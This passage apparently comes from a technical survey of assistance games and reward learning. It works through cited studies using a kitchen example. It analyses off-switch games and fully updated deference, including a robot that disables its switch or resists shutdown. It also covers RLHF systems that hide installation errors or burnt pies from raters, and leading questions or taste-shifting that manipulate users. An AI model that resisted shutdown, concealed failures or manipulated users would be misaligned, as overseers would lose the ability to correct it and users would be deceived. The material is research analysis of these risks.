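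Giving the robot a human model that predicted the demonstrations better did not make its guesses better. Milli and Dragan prove that this can happen with a small example, adapted here to the kitchen. On three evenings Alice wants apple, and she fetches apples twice and waits once. On six evenings she wants cherry, and she fetches cherries four times and waits twice. Model 1 predicts that she waits a third of the time whatever she wants, which matches the data exactly. Model 2 differs only in predicting, wrongly, that she waits two thirds of the time when she wants cherry. Her actual behaviour is four times as probable under Model 1 as under Model 2. Yet if the robot starts each evening believing apple and cherry equally likely, it gives the full list of correct goals a probability of 0.125 using Model 1 and 0.148 using Model 2.

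Model 2 does better because the robot's prior is also wrong. The prior treats apple and cherry as equally likely, but Alice wants cherry twice as often, and Model 2's exaggeration happens to compensate. With the right prior, Model 1 would be better at both tasks. Correcting one part of a human model can therefore make the robot perform worse if another part is still wrong.

This weakens the earlier advice that a robot should expect its users to teach. The evidence comes from one simple grid, and the participants believed they were teaching a person, so people might behave differently with a robot they know well. But until a designer has evidence about how the robot's users teach, it is safer for the robot to interpret them literally. Milli and Dragan suggest working on making robots easier to teach.

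### People who are still finding out what they want

So far Alice has always known θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has to discover her preferences by trying things. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward with its own fixed average. In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm in each round, the robot decides which arm to pull, and only the person sees the reward. In the kitchen, Alice orders a pie, the robot bakes that one or another, and only Alice knows whether she enjoyed it.

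If she already knows what she likes and makes only random mistakes, the robot can bake whatever she has ordered most often, and its total expected loss stays finite however long they continue. The same strategy can fail badly if she is still learning. Suppose her first blueberry pie is a poor one and she goes back to apple. The robot sees repeated orders for apple and keeps baking it, so she never learns that she would usually prefer blueberry. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can get stuck like this forever.

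A robot that knows Alice is learning can avoid this, provided she suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot serves each kind of pie occasionally, less and less often as time passes, and otherwise bakes the one she has ordered most. Alice eventually tries each kind enough times to judge it, and the share of rounds spent on inferior pies falls to zero.

A person who does well alone is not necessarily easier to help. Someone who reorders the same kind of pie if she liked the last one, and otherwise switches at random, will always do poorly alone, because she abandons even her favourite after one bad example. But if each pie is either good or bad, a robot helping her can work out from her next order whether she liked the last one. It can then learn as well as if it had tasted the pies itself, and the pair can match the best possible learner. In general,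 for the robot to choose wrongly among N options with probability at most f, the person's suggestions must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which is best. For 16 pies and a 10% error rate, that is 2.6 bits.

Chan and colleagues trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds of a four-armed bandit task. The table shows how much reward each robot added compared with leaving the learner alone.

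| How the person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows | Robot assumes she mostly repeats the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly repeats the best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Picks each arm with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Favours arms that might be good (a model of human choices) | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
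| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

When the robot had the right model, the person who switches after a loss ended up only 3.5 points short of always pulling the best arm, almost matching the best strategy without help, which fell 3.2 points short. When the robot assumed that people already knew their preferences, it did harm in four of the five cases. An imperfect model of learning was often good enough, since the one in the last column helped all four weaker learners. Even with the right model, the robots reduced the near-optimal learner's reward because their training was only approximate. A robot that just followed her suggestions would not have reduced her reward.

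In a variant where the robot could either act itself or let the person act, it learned to try the options first so that she could see what they were like, then watch what she chose, and then act on what it had learned.

An assistance policy can represent this kind of help, but a reward learner that collects its feedback while Alice is still experimenting can't, because it would treat her early guesses as settled tastes. The experiments, though, include no real people and no environment beyond the arms, and each robot practised against the exact learning rule it was built to expect. They show that a designer should model how a person learns, but not how to find out how real people learn. The finding about the easily helped person is also less surprising given that her choices reveal what she has just experienced.

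### When there may be no single θ

A deeper objection is that there might be no true θ for the robot to find. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change even with the order of the questions. They use this to argue that a sensible account of a person is complex, but it could also mean that a person has no settled preference on some matters until somebody asks.

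Some preferences may also be impossible to put on one scale. Suppose Alice can't rank her grandmother's apple pie against a cherry pie her daughter invented. She prefers the apple pie with ice cream to the apple pie without it, but she still can't rank the apple pie with ice cream against the cherry pie. No reward function can represent these preferences. If the two original pies had equal rewards, she would be indifferent between them, and adding ice cream would make her prefer the apple pie. If they had unequal rewards, she would have been able to rank them from the start.

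A designer could instead model Alice with several reward functions and count one pie as better only if all of them agree, so that the robot leaves the remaining choices to her. However, the standard versions of both formulations average over θ, which treats several values that Alice really holds as guesses about a single hidden one. An assistant that makes this mistake may keep asking her which pie she truly prefers, or take a reluctant answer as revealing her true preference.

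The objection is stronger when there are several people. Suppose Alice ranks the pies apple, blueberry, cherry, while Bob ranks them blueberry, cherry, apple and Carol ranks them cherry, apple, blueberry. Two of the three prefer apple to blueberry, two prefer blueberry to cherry, and two prefer cherry to apple, so no reward function agrees with all three majorities.

Reward learning has this problem too, because developers usually fit one reward model to the choices of many raters. If 60% of raters always prefer cherry and 40% always prefer apple, the Bradley–Terry model scores cherry 0.41 higher. That score describes one person with a mild preference for cherry, which none of the raters has. A policy that starts equally likely to serve either pie and is then optimised with β = 0.1 would serve cherry about 98% of the time.

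Some of this disagreement is easy to handle. If each person eats separately, each can have their own θ, and the robot only has to find out whom it is serving. An assistant can ask, and a reward model can use a description of the user in its prompt. For a single task such as tonight's pie, one θ may also be a good approximation even if Alice's values as a whole don't fit one scale.

Giving each person a separate θ doesn't help when everyone has to share one pie. The designer could have the robot maximise the sum of their rewards, but then has to decide how Alice's liking for cherry compares with Bob's liking for apple. Their choices don't settle this, because a ranking doesn't fix the scale of the rewards. A sum also gives Alice a reason to exaggerate. In the two-player game she never gains by misleading the assistant, since they share a reward function. When the robot also serves Bob, she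 may get her cherry pie by acting as though she can't bear apples, so the designer has to allow for strategic behaviour. A developer who pools raters' choices into one reward model also decides how to weigh people against one another, often without noticing.

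## Whether the system defers to people or tries to influence them

A robot that misjudges what Alice wants does less harm if she can stop it before it acts. A capable robot might be able to prevent that, for example by disabling its off switch. A robot defers when it lets a person's decision, such as pressing that switch, override its own choice. In some assistance games, the robot needs no special rule to defer, because deferring earns the most reward.

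### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a game in which the robot and Alice each make one decision. The robot can take a planned action immediately, without consulting Alice, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth U, which Alice knows but the robot doesn't.

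Suppose the robot wants to empty Alice's freezer to make room for pies. It thinks there is a 60% chance she would be pleased, worth +10, and a 40% chance she would be upset, worth −8. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 3.2 = 2.8. If the robot waits and Alice never makes mistakes, she lets it go ahead only if she would be pleased, for an expected value of 6. The robot therefore gains 3.2 by waiting and leaving the switch alone.

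In general, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where πᴴ(U) is the probability that Alice lets the action go ahead. If she never errs, Δ can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either good or bad. The gain exists only because her decision depends on U. If lightning shut the robot down 40% of the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, and acting at once would be better.

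Alice may press the switch by mistake, or fail to press it when she should. If she errs with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 9.2e, which falls below 2.8, the value of acting without waiting, once e is above about 35%. This threshold drops quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if Alice never errs | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
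|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.08% |

A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red button that stops the car.

A constant error rate is a simplification. For a noisily expert person, whose mistakes become rarer as more is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

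$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(\text{she overrules the robot's best guess})$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision responds to U. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

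In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it less certain than that, as a designer might do to get more deference, made it more willing to wait but less useful. The loss in usefulness was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### The same switch under a fixed reward

A reward learner that has finished learning can replace its belief with the mean reward. In the freezer example the mean is 2.8, and nothing Alice does later can change it, so the system doesn't treat her pressing the switch as evidence about the reward. If there is a 10% chance that she presses it, the system expects to lose 0.28, and it will disable the switch if doing so reduces the reward by less than that. It gets 2.8 on average, while the deferring assistant gets 6. A system that keeps only a point estimate of +10 expects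 to lose even more from a shutdown.

This reasoning applies only if the system plans over actions that affect the switch, so it has little bearing on a model that writes one reply and stops. Developers can also reward the robot for stopping when told to, since raters can prefer recordings in which it does. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies an AI system that learns when to act and when to ask. The system's incentive to ask comes from learned rewards rather than built-in uncertainty about the person's goal. The off-switch game is the special case of this setup in which the person always checks and can only permit the action or shut the system down. A reward for stopping doesn't have to fade as the robot learns Alice's tastes, but it works only in situations where the reward model scores stopping correctly.

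### After the assistant has learned

The best-known objection to deference based on uncertainty is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference*. It argues that the robot defers to Alice because she knows something about the reward that it doesn't, but it can learn this by watching her. Once it has learned everything it can, it learns nothing new from her decisions. It then maximizes the average of the rewards it still considers possible, just as it would maximize a fixed reward.

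A robot that foresees this may resist the switch before it has learned anything. Suppose it can disable the switch, leave the freezer alone and watch Alice until it knows what she wants. If she would be pleased, it empties the freezer for +10. If not, it does another job worth 4. The plan is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, more than the 6 it gets by deferring. The original game doesn't include this plan, because Alice's decision at the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give the robot a reason to disable the switch, learn and then decide.

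Rohin Shah, who raised the same point in his newsletter, doesn't think it's obviously bad, because a robot that does nothing until it has worked out how to be useful isn't catastrophic. He and Yudkowsky are more worried about a robot that becomes confident in the wrong goal.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates that case with an AI system that considers only three theories, all of them wrong: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When its programmers rush to shut it down, it resists and asks for their favourite colour. The answer resolves its uncertainty, and it starts filling the universe with red paperclips.

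Yudkowsky argues that making the system's uncertainty about its goal permanent doesn't help. If the system believes that people's behaviour reveals nothing about its true goal, it has no reason to treat a shutdown order as evidence about that goal. If it believes that nothing could resolve the uncertainty, it will average over the possible goals.

Stuart Russell, who leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and co-wrote the off-switch paper, replied in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He said that "do nothing and keep observing" is also an action, and the robot might be blocking a railway line while it observes. Unless it is certain that waiting is harmless, it should let people decide about waiting too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that leaving the robot on will do 50 units of harm, for a reason only Alice knows. Disabling the switch is then worth 7.6 − 5 = 2.6,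 and deferring is better again.

Russell also said that the paperclip system could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. His book *Human Compatible* recommends never doing that. As Shah summarises the proposal, the system would start with simple hypotheses and add more whenever the existing ones explained people's behaviour poorly. Shah thinks this could work in principle, but doubts it is computationally feasible and doesn't see how it would handle changing preferences. Russell adds that the prior doesn't have to contain the exact truth, because people will probably still do far better than they would unaided if it contains a goal that gives them 99.9% of the value they could have had.

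Yudkowsky answered that the system would stop listening to people once further evidence was worth less than the time and resources needed to collect it, even if the system was still uncertain. He also thinks that any learning rule people can currently write down would settle on values far from human ones. With a perfect rule, nobody would need to switch the system off, but if the rule were slightly wrong, the system still wouldn't let people edit it.

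Astral Codex Ten says the disagreement depends on whether the system can end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence will correct. Hadfield-Menell accepted part of the objection on Filan's podcast AXRP. He said that you don't need an off switch if the system's inference is right and its uncertainty is really gone, but that people's preferences may drift, so there may always be something left to learn. He also suspects that building systems that approach fully rational policies in the long run is a mistake.

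The two sides disagree more about how often the off-switch theorem's assumptions will hold than about the theorem itself. If a robot is 95% sure and is right 95% of the time, it serves Alice's interests by not deferring to her when she is careless. But people want an off switch mostly for cases where the robot's 95% confidence is misplaced, and the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

### Errors the switch was meant to catch

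Suppose the designer gives the robot a prior in which Alice will be either delighted with an empty freezer (+10) or mildly pleased (+2). The robot then believes that the switch could never prevent a loss, so if Alice runs towards the switch shouting, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a similar failure caused by a programming error. A person recommends actions to a robot, which decides whether to follow them. A parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the robot's copy of the reward function has a plus sign where the minus should be. The faulty robot expects 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends and whatever it believes about θ.

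The faulty sign and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, and the person then loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative no matter how she gives her orders. Carey then adds a shutdown button and tries several designs.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides for itself whether to obey the button | Ignores it | Negative |
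| Hard-coded to obey, and can't avoid the button | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded to obey, but can go around the button | Goes around it | Negative |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a working robot | 0 |
| Shutting down pays as much as continuing, and avoiding the button has a small cost | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, but avoiding the button brings a small gain | Goes around it | Negative |

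The last two rows differ only in whether avoiding the button is slightly worse or slightly better for the robot. A designer can't count on it being worse, because the robot might find a use for the button's parts. Carey says that a wrong prior would produce the same failures with trivial changes to the example.

Carey wants a shutdown module that is small enough to verify and that works even when the prior, the reward function and much else are wrong. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove it, and the table shows how difficult that is. Shah thinks Carey's and Yudkowsky's criticisms are worrying only if designers can't write down even a reasonable prior, and he calls that a strong claim. But Carey's example involves a single wrong sign, and software errors of that size are common.

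A correct prior isn't always enough either. Lazarski and Fisac attribute the literal robot's failure in their block-building game to actions that suit more than one goal. Such actions can keep the robot from becoming certain of the true goal, no matter how reliable the person is.

### When obedience is worth its cost

A designer could avoid all this calculation by having the robot do whatever Alice orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what she would lose as a result. In the paper's game, the person orders one of several actions in each round. The robot updates its estimate of θ from the orders and then obeys or does something else. Each round is independent of the last, so the robot has no reason to experiment.

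If the robot's model is correct, the best policy does better on average than blind obedience, unless the person always gives the best order, in which case the two do equally well. The robot learns what the person values from many orders, so it can correct the occasional bad one. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, but it learns from them more slowly.

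Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong list of features, the properties of an action that the person might care about. In their simulations, the person chose among ten actions and cared about ten features. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it should have been, though it still did better than a robot that always followed orders. When features were missing, it was less obedient and could do worse than the robot that always followed orders. Suppose Alice orders apple pie because a guest is allergic to cherries. The robot has learned that she prefers cherry but has no concept of guests, so it treats the order as a mistake and bakes cherry. Hadfield-Menell's thesis reports that a robot with missing features will still sometimes choose worse actions, however long it learns.

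The robot can sometimes detect that its model is missing features. Milli and colleagues proposed that it obey for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and check whether it would have obeyed each order if it had considered that order alone. The test relies on a robot that plans with the single θ that makes the orders most probable. Such a robot should obey almost any order it considers alone, as long as some θ makes that order the best choice. If it would have disobeyed many of the trial orders, its features are probably wrong, and it should keep obeying. When features were missing, a robot with this test did better than one without it, and when the features were right, it did just as well.

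Carey points out that a trial period can't catch every error. His example, adapted to the kitchen, is a robot that can't tell fresh apples from rotten ones. It sees Alice order apples every day, predicts her orders perfectly, and passes the trial. Then it starts choosing for itself and serves the rotten ones.

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that whether a system should defer depends on how well its designers think they have identified the relevant features. For a self-driving car, they may have done this well enough for the car to weigh an order before deciding whether to follow it. If they haven't, the robot should defer, at least for a long initial period. Milli and colleagues also recommend erring on the side of obedience for now. In their game, though, a bad order affects only one round. Outside the game, Alice could give a harmful order that she can't undo, and a strictly obedient robot would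 carry it out.

### Raters who see only part of the work

If people's feedback determines the reward, a system can also get more reward by changing what they see. Standard analyses of RLHF assume that raters see everything relevant. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption. Their main example is an assistant that installs software. If an installation fails, the assistant can send the error messages somewhere the user won't look. A user who sees no errors and thinks the installation probably worked then gives the assistant a higher rating.

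In their model, the person sees observations o and forms a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of states s that produced them. She compares two pieces of work by the value she expects from each under that belief. RLHF treats her choices as though she had seen the states themselves. If each state always produces the same observation, the value that it learns for a sequence is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

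where O(s) is what she sees and G is the true value. So even with unlimited data and careful raters, the policy maximises how good its work looks to them.

Suppose raters see only the top of each pie. A good pie is worth 10 and a pie with a burnt base is worth 0. From experience with ordinary bakers, they think a pie with a nice top has an 80% chance of being good all through, so they value it at 8. Careful baking delays dinner, which the raters notice, and the delay reduces the value by 3. The robot can also cut a slice to show the base, but that spoils the pie a little and reduces the value by 1.

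| What the robot does | How good it looks | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Bakes carelessly, burnt base out of sight | 8 | 0 |
| Bakes carefully | 5 | 7 |
| Bakes carefully and cuts a slice | 6 | 6 |

RLHF selects the first row. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the policy makes its work look better than it is. If the careless option didn't exist, RLHF would select the third row, where the robot spoils a good pie to impress the raters. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and they prove that when observations are deterministic, any policy that is optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of these faults.

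The raters mistakenly judge this robot as though it were an ordinary baker. If they knew its exact policy and reasoned perfectly, they would know that it burns its pies, and its apparent value would match its actual value. Lang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect this knowledge and reasoning from raters.

A developer could instead model what the raters believe. This helped in small experiments, but it doesn't always identify the true reward. In the pie example, a rating of 8 for a pie with a nice top could mean that good pies are worth 10 and burnt ones 0, or that both are worth 8. If raters never see a base, their choices would be the same in either case.

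Lang and colleagues also cite evidence from real training. In an early robotics experiment, evaluators misread the movement of a simulated hand. Two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, are cited as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when raters see only part of the work or have little time. In these studies, systems influence judgements of work they have already done. A system with regular users might go further and change the users themselves. In *Human Compatible*, as Shah summarises it, Russell argues that social media algorithms which maximise clicks have pushed people towards more extreme views, because extreme users are easier to predict. His argument rests on incentives, not an experiment, and the algorithms aren't RLHF, but they are also scored on how users respond.

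### Why an assistant might still hide something

In the assistance game, a burnt pie is worth 0 whether or not Alice notices, so the assistant gains nothing by hiding the burnt base. If she could order another pie in time for dinner, the assistant would do better by showing her the damage.

But hiding information can sometimes serve Alice's true goal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds that when the person and the assistant each see only part of the situation, even an optimal assistant may interfere with what the person observes.

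A kitchen example shows how this can happen. An apple pie and a cherry pie are on the counter, one fresh and one from yesterday, with date labels. For Alice, freshness is worth 3 and her favourite filling is worth 2. Tomorrow the robot will bake for her party, and the result will be worth 10 if it picks her favourite filling and 0 if it doesn't. Each filling is equally likely to be her favourite, and each pie is equally likely to be the fresh one. Alice takes the pie she will enjoy more tonight, without thinking about what the robot will learn.

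If the robot leaves the labels on, Alice always takes the fresh pie. She gets 4 on average tonight, but the robot learns nothing, so the party is worth 5, for a total of 9. If the robot removes the labels, she takes her favourite filling. Tonight's pie is worth only 3.5 on average, but the robot learns what to bake for the party, which is then worth 10, for a total of 13.5. The robot's best response to Alice is therefore to remove the labels.

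The robot has no reason to hide the labels if Alice can tell it which filling she likes. It can then leave them on, for a total of 14. It also has no reason to hide them if she chooses with tomorrow in mind, because she would then take her favourite even when it was stale. The robot hides the labels because Alice has no easier way to inform it, and designers can often provide one. Alice might also resent a robot that manages what she sees, but the robot will take that into account only if the designer has included it in the possible values of θ.

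The off-switch result also weakens when the players see different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to this case. Suppose Alice is at the office and the robot is deciding whether to throw out an old pie. Only the robot can see whether it is mouldy, and only Alice knows whether she still wants it. Each has a 50% chance of being true. Throwing out a mouldy pie is worth 10. Throwing out a good one is worth −8 if she wants it and 2 if she doesn't. The robot can ask Alice for permission but can't describe the pie.

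If the robot asks every time, Alice has to guess whether the pie is mouldy. Even when she wants the pie, letting the robot throw it out is worth (10 − 8)/2 = 1 on average, so she always says yes and sometimes loses a good pie she wanted. The average payoff is 3.5. The pair can do better if the robot throws out mouldy pies without asking and asks only about good ones. If Alice knows the robot does this, she can infer from the question that the pie is good and say no whenever she wants it, which raises the average payoff to 5.5.

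Under the best pair of policies, the robot sometimes acts without asking Alice, even though she makes no mistakes given what she knows. If the robot could send her a photograph, it could ask every time and still average 5.5. Someone who only saw the robot skip the question couldn't tell whether it was following this convention or had stopped giving her answer any weight.

### Steering the evidence or the person

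An assistant that learns while it acts can affect what it learns. This is harmless if the assistant treats a person's answer as evidence about a goal that already exists, but dangerous if the answer defines the goal.

Suppose the robot's reward is 10 for successfully making whatever filling Alice names. Apple pies always succeed, while half of the others fail and earn nothing. Alice wants apple with probability 0.5. If the robot asks a neutral question, she answers honestly, and it averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. But if it asks, "You'd like apple, wouldn't you?", she politely says yes every time, and it scores 10. Measured by the pie she actually wants, the average reward falls from 7.5 to 5, because she gets that pie only half the time.

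A correct assistance policy gains nothing from the leading question. Its human model predicts that she will say "apple" regardless of what she wants, so by Bayes' rule her answer leaves the belief at 0.5. More generally, an assistant that updates correctly can't expect any question to shift its belief, on average, in a direction it has chosen. With the neutral question, its belief that she wants apple rises to 1 in half of cases and falls to 0 in the other half, so the average is still 0.5.

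This protection requires the assistant to use one accurate model both to predict her answers and to interpret them. Suppose instead that a system learns by trial and error from a reward model that takes every "apple" at face value. It will discover that certain wordings lead to higher scores and use them more often, even without a theory of politeness. Frequent updates to the reward model would make this worse if the new feedback came from the same leading questions.

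Even a correct Bayesian assistant has a problem if it can change what Alice wants. The standard assistance game assumes that θ stays the same throughout. Suppose Alice gets one pie a month and values a cherry pie at 10 and an apple pie at 6, but cherries are available for only half the year. If the robot serves cherry when it can and apple otherwise, her pies are worth 96 to her over the year. But two months of only apple pies would change her taste so that she valued them at 10 as well.

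If her taste at each moment determines the score, changing it is the better plan, at 12 + 100 = 112. If her taste in January counts for the whole year, the same plan is worth only 72. The robot can know all this and still not know which total to maximise. Always using the January taste would make the robot ignore a taste that Alice had developed on her own and was glad to have. *Human Compatible* suggests learning people's preferences about how their preferences should change, so that Alice could approve of cookery lessons but not of a robot that hides the cherries. However, the robot might be able to influence those preferences too.

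### Whether to collect the feedback first

One response is to collect all the feedback before deployment and then freeze the reward. A robot in Alice's kitchen then can't get an easier goal by persuading her, because nothing she says will change its reward. Developers can also choose the questions themselves, show raters the base of the pie, and test the reward model before relying on it.

Freezing the reward removes only the policy's incentive to influence later updates to it. If raters gave high scores to pies whose burnt bases were hidden from them, the frozen reward will keep favoring such pies. A reward based on the user's approval still gives the policy a reason to manipulate her, and one that scores apple pies highly may give it a reason to change her taste. Freezing also removes the incentive to defer to people that comes from still having something to learn about the reward.

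Early feedback is probably safer for standards that should hold for every customer, such as not hiding damage or asking leading questions, because a system would benefit from bending them while it acts. The system has to learn tonight's filling from Alice during the task, and a wrong answer there spoils only one pie. The off switch should not depend solely on either arrangement, because a mistake in the reward or the prior could then disable it too.

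## Computing an assistant's behaviour, from small games to Minecraft

The designer's choice of human model, prior and kitchen rules determines the robot's best policy, but computing that policy is hard because the robot has to plan for each belief about θ it might hold as well as each state of the kitchen. With three fillings, a belief is a point in a triangle, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and each thing Alice does moves the robot's belief to another point.

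Exact methods avoid this infinity by comparing conditional plans, which specify the robot's response to each action Alice might take. The number of plans is finite if the task has a fixed length, but it grows extremely fast with the number of steps. If Alice and the robot have three actions each, there are 3 plans with one step, 81 with two, about 1.6 million with three and about 10^19 with four.

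Solvers discard plans that aren't the best at any belief, which often leaves a manageable number. But solving POMDPs is PSPACE-hard, so no shortcut is likely to work for every POMDP. *AssistanceZero* also cites a 2003 proof by Madani and colleagues that some planning problems of this kind are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

These results describe worst-case POMDPs. Assistance problems have some helpful structure, because the hidden part of the state never changes and one of the players knows it.

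### Working out Alice's move

Finding the optimal pair of policies is even harder than finding a best response to a fixed Alice, because the imaginary coach must choose among rules that cover every goal Alice might have. Malik and colleagues, whose cooking game came up earlier, found a way to avoid searching through these rules.

Planning runs backwards from the end of the task, so when the planner considers a step, it already has a candidate plan for how the robot will respond to each of Alice's actions. Suppose the robot will add apple if she fetches apples, blueberry if she opens the freezer, and cherry if she waits. For each filling she might want, the planner can look up where each of her actions would lead and pick the best one for her. This takes nine look-ups, while the coach would compare 27 rules. With ten fillings and five actions, it takes 50 look-ups instead of comparing almost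 10 million rules.

Let σ be a plan that starts with robot action a and continues with plan v(aᴴ) after Alice does aᴴ. Its value in state s, if her goal is θ, is

$$V_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a)\; V_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta)$$

This is a modified *Bellman update*, the standard step that computes the value of acting now from the values of what comes later. The maximum over aᴴ replaces the search over rules. The robot then chooses the plan with the highest average value under its belief. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal, because Alice knows everything she needs to choose her best action. The change reduces the computation in each step by a factor of |𝒜ᴴ|^|Θ|, the number of rules.

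The update also works if Alice makes mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each action given its value. This covers the noisily expert model and any other model in which her choices depend on those values.

In the cooking game with two ingredients, the time needed to find the optimal policy changed as follows.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
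|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Extra ingredients were harder to handle than extra recipes, because each ingredient gives both players another action, which multiplies the number of conditional plans. With three ingredients, the modified method took five seconds, while the standard one had not finished after two hours.

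For larger games, Malik and colleagues added the same idea to approximate solvers, including one that samples possible futures instead of listing them all. With four ingredients and four recipes, the modified sampler earned an average of 0.63 out of a possible 1 after 30,000 samples, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary version, although results varied widely between runs. One game they solved had about 10^10 states, but the person still wanted one of a few recipes. A method that stores a value for each goal can't handle a problem with 10^400 possible goals.

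### Helping to build an unknown house

*AssistanceZero* addresses a problem of that size. Its test environment is based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. A person and an assistant share a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each of which is empty or holds one of nine types of block. The person has a blueprint of a house that the assistant can't see. At each step, either player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Across all locations and block types, there are more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment.

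The reward parameters θ are the blueprint. An action earns 1 if it brings the grid a step closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes it a step further away. The blueprints are houses that people built when asked to make any house they liked, and the researchers kept some back for testing. An assistant can therefore learn what houses tend to look like without having seen the one it has to build.

Some help takes very little knowledge of the goal. For example, once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig out the middle. Adding decorations requires much more specific information. The players can't talk, so the assistant has to learn from the person's work and corrections. The task therefore tests how well an assistant helps someone while she works, but not whether it would ask good questions.

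The researchers first tried PPO, the algorithm developers often use in RLHF. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint. For the assistance problem, they trained it alongside a simulated person and tested it on 1,000 episodes with new houses. In the table, an action is the simulated person placing or breaking a block.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
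|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Assistants trained using PPO with memory were no help. One reason is that the reward is shared, so much of it depends on what the person does, and PPO cannot easily identify which of the assistant's actions were useful. The penalty for mistakes makes this worse. Suppose the assistant is 40% sure that a brick belongs in a certain place. Placing it earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, while doing nothing earns 0. Early in training, almost all its guesses are this poor or worse, so it learns to stop building and then gets little of the experience that would improve its guesses.

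The best PPO variant got extra training on which type of block to place and was rewarded only for its own actions. The researchers warn that this way of rewarding it could be dangerous. An assistant that gets credit only for its own blocks has a reason to stop the person from placing hers, so it is no longer playing an assistance game.

### Predicting the house and planning with the prediction

*AssistanceZero* attributes PPO's failure to having to learn what the person is building and how to respond at the same time, from a noisy signal. The paper's algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, learns the two separately. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations.

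AlphaZero can simulate a chess game because it has the rules. An assistant can't simulate ahead this way, because the next state depends on what the person will do and the reward depends on a blueprint the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict the person's actions and the reward. The network takes the history of the episode as input and has four outputs, or *heads*.

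| Head | What it gives the search | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which assistant actions to try first | The actions the search ended up favouring |
| Value | How much reward is still to come | The reward that did come |
| Goal | Probability of each block type at each location in the blueprint | The true blueprint |
| Human action | Probability of each thing the person might do next | What the simulated person did |

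The last two heads are the new ones. The goal head can learn from the true blueprint because training takes place in simulation.

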